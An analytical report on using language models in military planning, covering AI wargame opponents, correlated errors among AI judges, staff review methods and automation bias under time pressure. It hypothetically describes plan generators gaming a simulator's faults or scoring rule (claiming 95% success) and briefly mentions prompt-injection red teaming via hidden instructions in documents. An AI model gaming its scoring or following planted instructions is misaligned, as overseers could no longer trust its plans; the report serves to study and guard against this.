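More recent models still behave oddly as opponents. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at once, and each announced an intention that it didn't have to carry out. No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, from a minimal concession to surrender, even when it was losing.

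Deadlines coincided with large changes in behaviour. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a time limit but won six of eight with one. Claude won all six of its games without a limit and two of six with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change.

Both results matter for the bridge. If the simulated opponent never gives ground, the staff won't see what happens when the enemy pulls back and draws the infantry into an ambush. An order to take the bridge "by dawn" also sets a deadline, and a model playing the enemy might fight quite differently if someone left those two words out of its instructions. The staff can check this by running the game with and without them.

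Other evidence suggests that simulated opponents are too mild. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions as groups of students in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, roughly what guessing would produce with three to six options per menu. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, and seldom reasoned about how to beat an adversary. The students weren't professional planners, so disagreeing with them isn't necessarily a mistake.

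Payne's models were ruthless and Solopova's were diplomatic, even though both studies used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The studies used different model versions, roles, menus and instructions. In Chupilkin's experiment, one added sentence cut models' willingness to start a war by about two-thirds, which also suggests that wording matters a lot. "Play the enemy" is therefore too vague an instruction. The intelligence officer can instead list the responses the real enemy is capable of, such as blowing up the bridge early or pulling back to an ambush, and have the model play each one.

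### When one model writes, opposes and judges

The easiest arrangement is to have the same model draft the crossing, play the enemy and judge the result, but then all three roles share any error in its map data. Suppose the map shows firm ground on the far bank, where there is in fact a marsh. In the draft, the infantry walks to the bridge at 3 kilometres an hour. Because the marsh isn't on the map, the simulated enemy never shells troops stuck in it, and the judge approves the march time. The crossing succeeds in every game, but on the night of the real crossing the infantry sinks knee-deep in the marsh.

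A shared error is a mistake that an option's generator and checker both make because they use the same model, data or assumptions. A wargame exposes a flaw only if the enemy player attacks it and the judge rules that the attack works, so a blind spot in either role can hide it. An option also tends to contain the flaws that its generator couldn't recognise. A model that checks its own option can still catch a slip it makes only occasionally, such as a wrong time in one run out of five, because the slip probably won't recur when the model switches roles.

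Surviving a wargame is weaker evidence that an option is sound when the checker tends to make the same errors as the option's author. Suppose an option starts with an 80% chance of being sound, and a wargame wrongly rejects 10% of sound options. If the game exposes 70% of unsound ones, an option that survives has a 92% chance of being sound. If the same model plays every role and the game exposes only 20% of unsound options, the chance is 82%, so the staff has learned little beyond the 80% it started with.

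Using models from several developers helps less than one might hope. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI judges to pick the better of two answers. On one set of questions, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the formula used earlier for the DASH-2 options, the three judges together gave as much information as about 1.4 independent judges (3/(1 + 2 × 0.56)).

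Larger panels have the same problem. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families were worth about two independent votes when judging whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost every time. Changing the prompts and settings didn't remove the dependence.

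The evidence for mixing models from different developers is less clear. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check online shops' product labels, found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between frontier models from the same developer and those from different developers. They got the most independent information by adding smaller open models to the frontier ones, although the three frontier judges alone were slightly more accurate.

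None of these tests involved wargames, so the exact correlations may not apply to them. MA-Bench's AI judge agreed with human planners about as well as they agreed with one another, but it applied a marking list that experts had written. For the crossing, the most independent checks are probably those that don't use a language model, such as a soil survey of the far bank or a program that computes march times from separate map data.

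### Plans that exploit the simulator

Replacing the AI judge with a combat simulator removes some of these errors and adds others. A generator that tries many plans and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to find the simulator's mistakes. Suppose a fault in the simulator gives an unbeatable score to 2% of plans, perhaps those that cross at a map edge where the simulated enemy can't shoot. If the generator tries 200 independent plans and keeps the best, there is a 98% chance that the winner depends on the fault (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). Training on the simulator's scores makes this worse, because it steers the generator towards whatever scored well.

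The scoring rule can also be at fault. COA-GPT's score rewarded crossing bridges but apparently not taking the objective, so a generator trained on it for long enough could learn to send units across bridges even when crossing served no military purpose. Li and colleagues warn that rewarding enemy casualties or captured ground risks repeating the old mistakes of attrition warfare.

Epstein's rulebook has a similar weakness, because it sets the target number from the player's claim. A player that claims a 60% chance of success has to roll 9 or higher before any adjustments, while one that claims 90% needs only a 3 or higher. The scripted players couldn't exploit this, but a generator rewarded for winning under that rule would soon learn to claim 95% for everything. Professional rigid games avoid the problem by using tables that don't depend on what players claim.

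Documented cases of a plan generator exploiting a combat simulator are hard to find, but the risk is a fairly safe inference from how optimisation works. A staff can test for it by playing the winning plan in a second simulator built by another team, or by changing the one feature the win seems to depend on. If the crossing succeeds only when the enemy's mortars have a range of exactly 4 kilometres, the staff should find out their real range before taking the plan further.

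A simulator can also ignore things that should matter. Vidra and colleagues found during development that their setting for scenario framing had no effect on the plans, so their test measured exactly zero sensitivity to framing. Someone who didn't know about the fault might have concluded that the plans were robust. Before trusting a simulator on the crossing, a planner can double the river's width and check whether the crossing takes longer.

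### The case for many runs

Despite these problems, machines have one large advantage in wargaming because they can play many more games than a staff can. A staff with one evening might play the crossing against two enemy responses. If 5% of the plausible responses would defeat the plan, two games picked at random have about a 10% chance of including one, and 60 games have a 95% chance. Officers also get tired and may hesitate to defeat the commander's favourite plan, while a program can test the reserve leaving at every five-minute interval through the night.

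This advantage depends on the responses differing in substance. As with the DASH-2 options, sixty versions of the same march by the reserve count as little more than one. The model opponent must also be able to produce the real enemy's best response. If it never gives ground, the staff will see no feigned retreats, however many games they run. An officer can check both conditions by sorting the games by what the enemy did and asking which response is missing.

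The rulings also have to be accurate enough, because many runs can produce many false alarms. Suppose each game turns on one ruling, and the judge wrongly rules against the plan one time in twelve. A plan with no real weakness would then lose about 17 games out of 200. If those losses are scattered over many enemy moves, random judging errors are a likely explanation. If 15 of them follow an early demolition of the bridge, the staff has probably found a weakness in the plan or a fault in how the judge handles demolitions. An engineer can tell which by looking at the bridge and estimating how long the enemy would need to wire it.

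Machine wargaming is therefore most useful for finding ways the plan could fail, which people should then check. Planners can spend less time on the 183 games the plan won, and they shouldn't put its 92% win rate on the commander's slide as the chance of success.

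## Red teaming and staff review

A wargame tests a plan only against the moves someone thinks to play. A staff also needs people who ask whether the plan's facts are true, what it assumes and what it leaves out. Armed forces give part of this work to a red team, a group that challenges a plan's assumptions and reasoning or thinks like the adversary.

AI developers also use the term "red teaming" for security testing. Their red teams need software specialists, who attack the model itself, for example by hiding an instruction in a scanned document to see whether the model follows it. Their findings apply to every plan the tool writes. A military red team attacks one plan, such as a river crossing, and might find that the enemy could let the infantry over and then cut it off. Routine staff review is more limited, with officers confirming that the plan follows the order, that the unit names and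 times are right, and that no section is missing.

A brigade needs to red-team the model, red-team the plan, and have its staff check that the plan is feasible. A model that ignores every hidden instruction can still write a plan with an open flank, and a clever plan can still send heavy trucks over a weak bridge. A vendor's statement that experts red-teamed its tool doesn't show that a particular plan will work.

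### A review sequence for one option

Suppose the language model has revised the crossing plan after the wargame. The boats now leave at 01:00, and the battery switches its fire to the reserve's road when the last boat lands. Before reading any draft, two officers separately spend twenty minutes listing the judgments a plan for this mission must contain. The review then has six steps.

1. **Trace each fact to a source.** An officer writes the order, map or report behind every number, place and unit in the draft. Nobody can find a source for the speed of the current, so the engineers measure it.
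2. **List the assumptions and ask which would sink the plan.** If the radios fail, runners can carry orders. If the far bank is a marsh, the infantry arrives too late, so the staff checks the bank first.
3. **Compare the draft with the officers' list.** The draft never says who takes over on the far bank if the battalion commander is hit, or which report should make the brigade call off the crossing.
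4. **Ask what the enemy would gain if it had planted the inputs.** A false report that the reserve is asleep in camp could cost the brigade a battalion.
5. **Have each specialist check a slice.** The artillery officer takes the fire plan and the logistics officer takes the fuel. They then spend fifteen minutes reading the slices against each other, because two correct slices can still clash.
6. **Record dissent.** The intelligence officer thinks the reserve will move by 01:30. The record gives her reason, what evidence would settle the matter and what the commander decided.

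The officers' list matters because tracing facts can't expose a missing one, and omissions were the commonest failure in the machine-written mission analyses that MA-Bench scored. Working separately also lets the officers estimate what both have missed. Suppose one lists ten judgments, the other lists eight, and five appear on both lists. A standard estimate of the total is

total = (first list × second list) / overlap = (10 × 8) / 5 = 16

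The two lists contain 13 different judgments, and about three more are probably missing from both. This estimate assumes that the officers overlook things independently. Officers with the same training tend to have the same gaps, so the number missing is probably higher, and a third list from an engineer or an ally would help more than one from a classmate.

This sequence combines separate techniques, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

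### Planted inputs

Biased, incomplete or adversarial data can distort AI-supported decisions in unpredictable ways, according to the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations*. An enemy that knows the planning tool reads intercepted radio traffic can exploit this by broadcasting false traffic, without breaking into the tool.

A report that the enemy can easily fake is weak evidence, even if it looks convincing. Suppose the staff thinks there is a 50% chance that the reserve is in camp. Ordinary radio chatter from the camp is 90% likely if the reserve is there. If the enemy often fakes this chatter, it might still be 60% likely when the reserve has left. Hearing it therefore raises the chance that the reserve is in camp only from 50% to 60%. A scout's direct view of the trucks, which would mislead the staff perhaps 10% of the time, would raise it from 50% to 90%. A generated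 plan may cite both reports in the same way, so the reviewer has to judge how much weight each one deserves.

A staff can't check every input this carefully, but it can rank them by how much the enemy would gain from a false one and how easily the enemy could produce it. The reserve's position comes first, because false chatter is easy to produce and could strand a battalion on the far bank. A false report that a distant ford is too deep would gain the enemy little, because the plan doesn't use that ford. The staff should also count sources rather than reports, so if the tool cites three summaries of one intercept, they count as one piece of evidence.

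### Premortems

In a premortem, the team assumes that its plan has already failed and writes down plausible reasons. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) argues that projects often fail because people are reluctant to voice doubts during planning, and that a premortem makes it safe to do so. For example, a captain who would hesitate to tell the colonel that a planned crossing is a bad idea can explain how it might have failed. *Plan like a Stoic* (From the Green Notebook, 2020) notes that the Army's *Red Team Handbook* includes the technique.

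Collins's *The premortem* summarises a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Students who did a premortem, which meant imagining that the plan had failed, lost about twice as much confidence as those who listed its pros and cons or only its cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

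Lower confidence helps if a staff is overconfident, but taking ten points off every estimate doesn't separate good crossings from bad ones. To do that, someone has to check the reasons, for example by walking the far bank. Confidence later rises again, and a staff that has fixed five imagined failures may feel safer than the fixes justify.

Reports of premortems in practice are favourable, but they come from people who use the method. Between 2002 and 2007, a red team reviewed about two dozen concepts and strategies for the Pentagon's civilian leadership and the Joint Staff. An Atlantic Council article co-written by the team's leader reports that the premortem taught the team and the sponsors something new every time. The article doesn't compare the premortem with an ordinary discussion of the same length, which might also have taught them something.

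A language model can list fifty causes of failure in seconds, but officers who start from its list may stop there. They will probably do better to list their own causes first and then ask the model for more.

### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

Many staffs appoint a devil's advocate, an officer who argues against the plan regardless of his or her own opinion. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that this works as well as real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) includes her description of an experiment on how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant favoured a low award and learned that two others agreed. In some groups, another member argued for a high award. Participants believed either that this member was sincere or that the experimenter had asked him or her to take that position. The arguments were identical in both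 cases because the researchers had written them in advance.

The role-player seemed mainly to prompt thoughts that supported the participant's original view. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that someone who truly disagrees stimulates others' thinking, but that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. She adds that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees others to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong.

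However, a commander can assign a devil's advocate every night but can't order sincere dissent. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Some used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which people build a rival plan on opposing assumptions and debate the two. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. That makes the role a reasonable choice for the second step of the review, if the staff has the time.

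A staff can also look for dissent it already has. Before the meeting, each officer could privately write down the chance that the crossing is sound. If the answers are 85%, 80%, 85% and 40%, the officer who wrote 40% should speak first. This takes two minutes and brings out a doubt that an officer actually holds. If all four officers write 85%, the commander can still appoint a devil's advocate.

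### Outlining before reading the draft

Layton and colleagues' experiment with airline pilots showed that an early machine suggestion can shape how skilled people reason. An obvious remedy is to have planners outline their own option first. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested a similar approach with 393 people recruited online.

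Participants played city council members. A company had contaminated the town's water and offered to deal with the contamination if the town dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay defending a decision. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgment of a document's reliability, and lost points for fabrications, repeated arguments and writing errors. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. A chatbot that could answer questions about all the documents was available to them at different times.

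| Chatbot available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third of the time | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 |

With 30 minutes, people who began on their own scored higher than those who had the chatbot from the start, and with 10 minutes they scored lower. This reversal was statistically significant, but the differences among the 30-minute groups were not, so the evidence for working alone first is only suggestive.

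The chatbot was useful for criticism late in the task. In the 30-minute groups, people who got it for the last ten minutes made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. The gap between arguments for and against the offer averaged 3.4, compared with 4.4 for those without the chatbot. Eight people who had written only arguments against the offer each added about two in its favour. A planner could likewise outline the crossing without a model, then ask one for the best case for the road.

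Medical trials give less support to either order. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, those who saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own averaged 85% and those who gave their own first averaged 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians with conventional resources averaged 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%.

The *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* tested clinicians on difficult kidney cases. Those with AI help included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those without. Seeing the AI's answer rarely led them to abandon a correct first answer. But GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, so clinicians must often have kept a wrong answer when the model offered a right one. Committing to an answer first may make people more likely to keep it, whether it is right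 or wrong.

A diagnosis is usually right or wrong, whereas a plan depends on how the planner understood the whole problem. Zhi's essay task is closer to planning in that respect, although its participants weren't officers. On this evidence, a short outline is worth making when there is time. It should cover the concept, the main risk and the judgments the plan must contain. A full rival plan takes far more work, and this evidence doesn't show that it would protect the staff any better.

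### Written reasons before acceptance

Staff who have read the draft can still accept it too quickly. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested a simple way to slow such decisions. In a university data science course, 129 students wrote short research proposals and received eight AI suggestions for improving them. The researchers had designed four to be bad, such as one that cited invented studies. All the students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, but a randomly chosen half also had to write a reason for each decision.

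Students who had to write reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, a difference that could be due to chance. Requiring reasons is better than giving a general warning about AI, which may make people reject good and bad advice alike. Excluding students who accepted every suggestion, the typical student took about five minutes to make the eight decisions if they had to write reasons, and two minutes if they didn't.

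Suppose officers review 100 options, 20 of them unsound. If they behaved like these students, giving written reasons would cut the number of unsound options they accept from 13 to about 8. With the bridge payoffs, that is a gain of about 19 points, and the writing takes a few minutes. It is uncertain whether the result transfers to officers, because a student revising a proposal risks very little and has no superior waiting for an answer.

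Many of the students' reasons were shallow. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", or on the principle that more evidence is always good. Some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same few words. They were best at explaining logical errors and less clear when a suggestion didn't suit their project, but a bad plan may well be one that doesn't suit the situation. A headquarters could ask for a reason specific enough that it would be false of some other plan. "Good use of terrain" would fit almost any plan, but a scout can check that "the bend hides the boats from the observation post".

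### A second model as critic

A staff with too few officers may ask another language model to find flaws in a draft plan. An objection that officers can check is useful even if the model is unreliable. For example, if the objection is that a plan for a boat crossing allows no time to unload the boats, an officer can check the timetable. The model's approval is less useful because the staff has to trust its judgment, and AI judges from different developers often share errors.

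An objection from a model told to find fault is, by itself, weak evidence that a plan is unsound. Suppose such a model objects to 95% of unsound plans and 90% of sound ones, and 20% of all plans are unsound. An objection then raises the chance that a plan is unsound only from 20% to about 21%. The staff should therefore ask the model for the three objections that would most damage the plan if true, and check those. Models may also give way under pressure, as the War College examiners found, so a colonel who argues with the model may get it to withdraw a valid objection.

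*Beyond Recommender* (2024) found a similar trade-off in experiments on AI critics. An AI playing devil's advocate made people less likely to follow bad advice but more likely to ignore good advice, whether the AI performed well or badly. When the AI performed poorly, having it analyse the problem without directly recommending an answer reduced both errors. A staff with a weak tool might therefore ask it for the arguments for and against the crossing, without a recommendation.

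An AI critic may help junior officers more than it improves the plan. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes group discussions in which a language model played devil's advocate. One junior member felt less isolated because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". The effect on decisions was subtle, and another thought the AI wasn't worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same. Nemeth's doubts about assigned dissent may also apply to a model that always objects, because it too is playing a role, though her experiment didn't involve machines.

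A staff can measure how independent a critic is by planting known flaws in old plans. Suppose it plants 20, and the model that wrote the plans finds 9 of them when asked to check its own work. A second model finds 10, but the first model had already found 8 of those, so the second adds only 2. The intelligence officer finds 7, of which 5 are new, so she adds more than the second model despite finding fewer flaws overall.

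A second model is likely to add more if it works from different information. Planners could give it the original scout reports without showing it the draft, or give it a newer soil survey. If both models rely on a map that omits a marsh, using a model from a different developer won't help.

Another model can also show how predictable the plan is. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, writes for the Modern War Institute that generative AI can make individual work more polished while making different people's solutions more alike, which would help an adversary anticipate them. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) calls this loss of variety "algorithmic monoculture". A red team could give a model on a secure network only what the enemy knows and ask it ten times where the brigade will cross the river. If eight answers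 name the planned site, the enemy may have predicted it too and may already have mortars aimed there.

### Two accounts from planning staffs

Planners at US Forces Japan used language models more to generate rival versions of a plan for comparison than to critique plans. They did most of this work on classified networks with one of Anthropic's Claude models, and also tried models from other companies. Denzel says comparing where the versions fail also exposes plans that only appear to differ, and he wants staffs to present that comparison in a form others can audit.

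For the bridge, the staff could compare the road, valley and boat plans by writing down what would defeat each. If the road plan fails when the reserve moves early and the boat plan fails on soft ground, the commander can see the risk that comes with each plan. If all three need the battery in two places at once, the commander has to set a priority. The comparison can't reveal a hazard that is missing from all three plans, so the staff still needs the independent list.

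Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, describe four exercises at the Marine Corps' Command and Staff College in which a small number of students could use a language model. Students working in their own specialty often found its answers redundant. Chapa and Cantu recommend fixed checkpoints at mission analysis, comparison of options and risk assessment, where planners would compare their own analysis with the model's. Their surveys and usage records show when students used the tool and what they thought of it, but not whether it improved their plans.

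Chapa and Cantu also found that students tended to turn to one another instead of to the model, which they see as a reason to build the tool into the team's routine. But staffs also catch mistakes by talking to one another, and automation can reduce that. Hay describes NASA flight-deck experiments in which crews using electronic checklists with automated cues talked less before deciding, and followed wrong cues more often, than crews using paper checklists. At a checkpoint, officers should therefore compare their own views before they consider the model's.

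### Can officers judge plans they no longer build?

All these methods depend on reviewers knowing what a good plan looks like. Officers have traditionally learned this by writing plans, and a tool that drafts every option could take that practice away. Pfaff warns that cognitive skills may decay and become too difficult to regain when people need them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat similarly argue that *coup d'œil*, Clausewitz's term for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly, develops through repeated independent judgment, and that deferring to a machine replaces that judgment.

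These claims rest on argument, and direct measurements of planners' skill before and after a staff adopts AI are hard to find. Zhi and colleagues provide limited related evidence. In their 30-minute groups, people who never had the chatbot could summarise about 3.0 of the seven documents from memory, compared with 2.0 for those who had it throughout. Someone who doesn't remember a report is unlikely to notice that the plan ignores it. But this was a single task, and it measured memory of the material, not a lasting loss of skill.

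The usual reply is that armies can train reviewers. *Practical Thinking*, by Fallesen, Michel and colleagues, describes reasoning lessons that the US Army Research Institute developed for officers. *Bias Vs. Bots* proposes training built around a fictional operation, Broken Signal, in which leaders must make decisions while an adversary disrupts and distorts their information. Courses like these could well teach officers to trace facts, question assumptions and look for planted reports, because those tasks follow a procedure.

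Training is less likely to replace experience in finding omissions. An officer who once forgot to say when a battery should switch targets, and had to explain it afterwards, will look for that instruction in every later plan. The two officers who write the independent list draw on such memories. If neither has built a plan, they will probably copy the list from a manual or ask a model for it. A copied list won't closely fit the mission, and a list from the drafting model may well have the same gaps as the draft.

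The Army could test whether building plans by hand helps planners find flaws in machine drafts. Hay wants it to study how soldiers work with AI under fatigue and stress at its combat training centres. The Army could randomly assign half of a group of planners to build one plan a month by hand while the others only review machine drafts. After six months, both halves would look for the same planted flaws. If the reviewers did as well as the builders, staffs could safely give up much of the hand work. Until somebody runs such a test, a brigade can have its officers take turns outlining an option before they open the machine's draft. Each outline takes about twenty minutes and gives the officer some practice.

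## How reliance should change when time is short

When time is short, planners may have to change how much they rely on a machine's option a good deal, but their trust in it should stay the same. A deadline doesn't make the option sounder, even if officers feel they have no choice but to trust it. If a plan for the bridge had a 70% chance of being sound at noon, it has the same chance at midnight with the commander waiting, provided the facts behind it haven't changed. The deadline does change how practical it is to check the plan and how valuable the fallback is. A brigade that has to act within ten minutes can't spend twenty outlining its own option, let alone run a full review.

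### What a check is worth

Suppose a check costs c, in the same points as V, L and F. It catches a share s of unsound options and wrongly rejects a share f of sound ones. If the fallback is worth 0, checking an option beats adopting it unchecked when

(1 − p)sL − pfV > c

The first term is the loss that the check prevents, and the second is the value it throws away by rejecting sound options. If the option is too doubtful to adopt unchecked, the staff has to compare the check with the fallback instead. Checking is then better when

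p(1 − f)V − (1 − p)(1 − s)L > c

With the bridge payoffs, V is 1, L is 4 and F is 0, so the adoption threshold is 80%. In this example, the check catches 70% of unsound options and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. At p = 0.9, adopting without a check is worth 0.5 points on average, and checking first raises this to 0.69 before subtracting any loss from the delay. The staff should check if the delay loses less than 0.19 points, and otherwise adopt the option unchecked. At p = 0.6, adopting unchecked would lose 1 point on average, so the alternative to checking is the fallback. Checking then gains only 0.06 points over the fallback, so the staff should use the fallback if the delay would lose more than that.

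Suppose the brigade loses 0.01 points for each minute of delay, because the enemy may blow up the bridge at any time. A five-minute check loses 0.05 points and is worth making in both cases, but a twenty-minute check loses 0.2 and isn't worth making in either. If the check takes twenty minutes, the staff with the 90% option should adopt it unchecked and the staff with the 60% option should reject theirs, although both face the same deadline.

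The same formulas give the range of options worth checking at each price.

| Price of the check | Use the fallback | Check first | Adopt unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 57% | 57% to 97% | Above 97% |
| 0.2 | Below 67% | 67% to 90% | Above 90% |
| 0.4 | Below 76% | 76% to 83% | Above 83% |

As the penalty for checking rises, the range worth checking narrows around the 80% threshold, and above a penalty of 0.48 no option is worth checking. A hurried staff should therefore use its limited time to check the options it is least sure whether to adopt.

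The harm a check does depends on what it delays, not on its length alone. If it is 00:40 and the boats can't leave until 01:00, a twenty-minute check delays almost nothing. If the check ends after the brigade's last chance to cross, the mission fails. A commander can also reduce the delay by starting whatever every option requires, for example by moving the boats to the river while the artillery officer reads the fire plan.

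### What haste does to the check, the fallback and the facts

A hurried check usually catches less. If it catches 40% of unsound options instead of 70%, its value at p = 0.9 falls from 0.19 to 0.07. If hurried officers also reject 30% of sound options, the check does more harm than good even if it takes no time. At p = 0.6, an option that passes the careful check has an 82% chance of being sound, just above the threshold, but passing the hurried check leaves only a 69% chance. The staff should use the fallback whatever the hurried check finds, so it can skip the check.

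Haste can also make the fallback worse, perhaps because the staff has no time to finish its own plan or because waiting exposes the brigade to artillery fire. When F isn't 0, checking beats unchecked adoption if

(1 − p)s(L + F) − pf(V − F) > c

Under fire, with F at −1, the careful check on the 90% option is worth only 0.03 points, because a mistaken rejection now sends the brigade back to a bad position. The same check on the 60% option is worth 0.72 points, because adoption and the fallback are now equally bad and the staff has no basis for choosing between them without it. If each minute under fire loses the brigade 0.03 points, the check is worth doing on the first option only if it takes no more than one minute, and on the second if it takes up to 24.

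Old or missing facts lower p itself. Suppose a scout saw the enemy's reserve in camp at 22:00, and a plan has a 90% chance of being sound if the reserve is still there but will fail if it has left. If there is a 5% chance each hour that the reserve leaves, the plan's chance of being sound falls to 77% by 01:00 (0.9 × 0.95³), which is below the threshold for the safe brigade. The staff then has good reason to trust the plan less than it did at 22:00, even though the approaching deadline makes it more tempting to accept.

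### Experiments with a clock running

People tend to follow machines more when they are hurried, though the experiments mostly use tasks much simpler than planning. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 316 people played doctors to sick aliens by solving logic puzzles. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants had timers on the screen, including one that showed a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle. The score gives half credit for the second-best medicine, and overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong or second-best answers that people adopted.

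| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | n/a | n/a |
| Advice shown first | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Advice shown after own answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

The timer cut the score of people without help by 15 points and that of people with the AI's help by 3. Because their unaided judgment had become worse, it was partly reasonable for people to lean on the AI more. The overreliance column alone could therefore mislead a planner into thinking that the timer had just made people careless. The hurried participants who saw the advice first still beat the AI, which would have scored 70% alone.

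An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 159 people who worked both with and without timers, had less clear results. With timers, overreliance on advice shown first rose from 51% to 56%, which could be due to chance, and unaided scores didn't fall. However, people who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers were gone. This should worry a headquarters, because its staff may likewise keep skipping checks after a crisis ends.

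In the larger experiment, hurried participants who answered before seeing the advice took about 14 seconds longer per puzzle and scored about the same on average. Answering first did seem to help people prone to overreliance. In an exploratory analysis, they scored 70% on hard puzzles when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice first. This fits with the essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues, in which working alone first seemed useful when participants had thirty minutes but not when they had ten. A hurried staff might therefore outline its own option for a harder task, such as a river crossing, and skip the outline for an easier one, such as a road march.

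In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated recognition system that they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. They changed their answers on 17.7% of trials at 2 seconds and 14.8% at 10. With the system's help, they were right 77.6% of the time at 2 seconds and 79.8% at 10, much less often than the system alone.

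Participants didn't accept significantly more of the system's errors when hurried, but the system made only two errors at each speed, too few to show whether time pressure matters. They did seem to respond to their own doubt, switching to the system's answer on about three in ten trials when they had guessed and about one in fifteen when they had felt certain. These rates were similar whether the system was right or wrong.

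Whether relying more on a machine helps depends mainly on how reliable it is. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* found that hurried people searching for targets in a drone simulation depended more on the aid, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time tended to ignore a very good aid and did worse than it would have done alone, while hurried people complied and did as well as the aid or better. So a deadline can correct algorithm aversion, but it would also make a staff rely more on a machine they ought to distrust.

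Haste also makes people search less. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images by uncovering small patches with a mouse. Those with 5 seconds per bag detected threats less well than those with 10, and uncovered less of the image when the bag was safe. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey used a simulated medical search. According to Hua and colleagues' summary, a highly reliable aid offset the loss of accuracy caused by time pressure, but people with the aid searched the images less when hurried. An officer checking a plan for a missing instruction has a similar task, because they must check the whole plan to confirm that nothing is wrong.

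In the experiment closest to staff work, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, participants matched missiles to missions. They used the automation significantly more often when time ran short, but the researchers found no significant change in how participants solved the problem. By contrast, Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people with less time to reconsider their first answer usually relied on the AI less, presumably because keeping an answer is quicker than changing it.

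None of this shows how tired officers would treat a full plan. Hay writes for the Modern War Institute that nobody yet knows how automation bias will appear in Army units under combat stress.

### Patriot and Aegis

Long before anyone is in a hurry, an organisation can decide how much its people will rely on a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. The two services instilled very different habits in their crews, although both systems can automatically identify aircraft and missiles, pick out threats, and fire unless somebody stops them.

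In its 2002 guidance, the Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, noting that crews have very little time to decide once the system has classified an object as a ballistic missile. Training emphasised rote drills, and Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In the friendly-fire accidents of 2003, the system was sometimes in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified track. The crew had formal control but was in the habit of treating the system as fully automatic. In 2005, the Defense Science Board attributed the accidents to a series of human and machine failures, including operating rules that didn't suit the mission.

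The Navy gave people more of the work of identifying radar tracks. Several qualified sailors help identify each one, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. Yet in 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people, while it was also fighting Iranian vessels. Its crew had reported that the aircraft was descending when Aegis correctly showed it climbing.

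These accidents show that stress can turn either policy into a disaster, but a handful of accidents in decades of use can't show which service had the better policy. The Army's reasoning about ballistic missiles was sensible, because a crew that waits may be killed. With an aircraft that might be friendly, firing wrongly causes a far greater loss, and the crew may have more time to check. A default written for one of these situations could easily have shaped how crews behaved in the other.

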